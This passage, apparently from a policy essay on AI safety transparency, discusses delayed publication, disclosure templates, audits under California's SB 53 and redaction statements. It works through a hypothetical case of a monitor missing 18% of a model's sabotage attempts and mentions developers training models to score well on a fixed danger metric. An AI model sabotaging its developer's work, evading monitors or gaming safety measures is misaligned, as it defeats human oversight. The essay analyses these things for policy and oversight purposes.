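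There is less direct evidence for delayed publication, but the argument for it is good. Competitors lose interest in a method once they have something better, so a delay should remove most of the commercial harm. It would also expose other motives, since a company that still refuses to publish after its rivals have moved on is probably not worried about competition. However, a warning about a model may be useless once the company has replaced it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results came out late, and readers had to wait for even the basic findings. Delay therefore suits technical detail, provided that officials get the findings at once.

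The best evidence for fixed templates comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic gave details on the European form that they had left out of their California disclosures. But they still evaded the form's most sensitive question, so a template needs someone to send back incomplete answers. Experience with SEC comment letters suggests that even modest pressure of this kind makes companies more specific.

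Safety is harder to report on a standard template than training data. Singer and colleagues write that lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. They treat the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. A template that required one official measure of danger could go out of date within months, and developers might train models to score well on that measure. It would be safer to ask for facts that stay meaningful, such as whether the company ran a test, on which model and with how many attempts. Charnock and colleagues leave the design of templates to future work.

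Audits would address the lack of routine checks on whether AI developers comply. SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Recommendations that California published in November 2026 would go much further, with baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Two recently signed laws would help supply the auditors. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a public register with standards of independence.

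Outside reviewers with substantial access have found things that public documents didn't show, including weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. These findings are fairly strong evidence for audits, although they come from companies that chose their own reviewers. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature while companies make so few claims an auditor could test. State standards would help only if they were specific enough that a company could fail to meet them.

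Good auditors are also scarce. Three contributors and advisers to the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives developers' filings. All three moves may be good for safety, but they show that developers, regulators and critics recruit from the same small pool.

A redaction statement is the easiest remedy, since a reviewer only has to say what kind of material is missing and whether it mattered. It removes much of the doubt about whether there was anything to hide. METR included one in each of its two reviews of 5 November. In its assessment of the acceleration, it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its review of the August report, it said that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. But METR also found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing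 the secret information, so even an honest statement can be vague where readers most need detail.

### One finding, reported three ways

Suppose a developer tests the system that monitors its internal models. Its staff have a model attempt 200 hidden acts of sabotage, and the monitor misses 36 of them, or 18%. The company could report this in three ways:

- **Generic:** "We monitor our internal models and regularly test our safeguards."
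- **With a declared redaction:** "In 200 attempts at sabotage, our monitor missed [redacted]. We removed the figure for security reasons."
- **As a range, with a reviewer's statement:** "In 200 attempts at sabotage, our monitor missed between 10% and 25%." The reviewer adds that the company withheld descriptions of the successful attempts, and that the reviewer has read them and reached conclusions that don't depend on them.

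Any developer could publish the generic sentence, including one whose monitor missed 90% of the attempts. The redacted version is better because readers know that the test took place, how large it was and that there is a result. But they can't assume the worst about the deleted number, because a cautious security team might delete 2% as readily as 60%.

Readers can get most of what they need from the range. If a model made ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 65% at a miss rate of 10%, and 94% at a miss rate of 25%. Either way, the company shouldn't rely on this monitor alone to stop a persistent model. At the exact miss rate of 18%, the chance would be 86%, which would hardly change that judgement. An attacker would learn that the monitor is imperfect, which they would have assumed anyway, but not how to get past it.

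But the company shouldn't choose the range itself, because senders in the Munich experiment picked ranges that flattered them. This developer could truthfully write that its monitor "missed fewer than half". Bands fixed in advance, as on the European form, would prevent that. The reviewer's statement assures readers that the withheld descriptions don't contain something worse, such as 36 successes that all used the same simple trick.

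Anthropic's August statement that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast shows why the limits matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. Anthropic could have conveyed both its estimate and its doubts by using a fixed band of 1.5 to 2.5.
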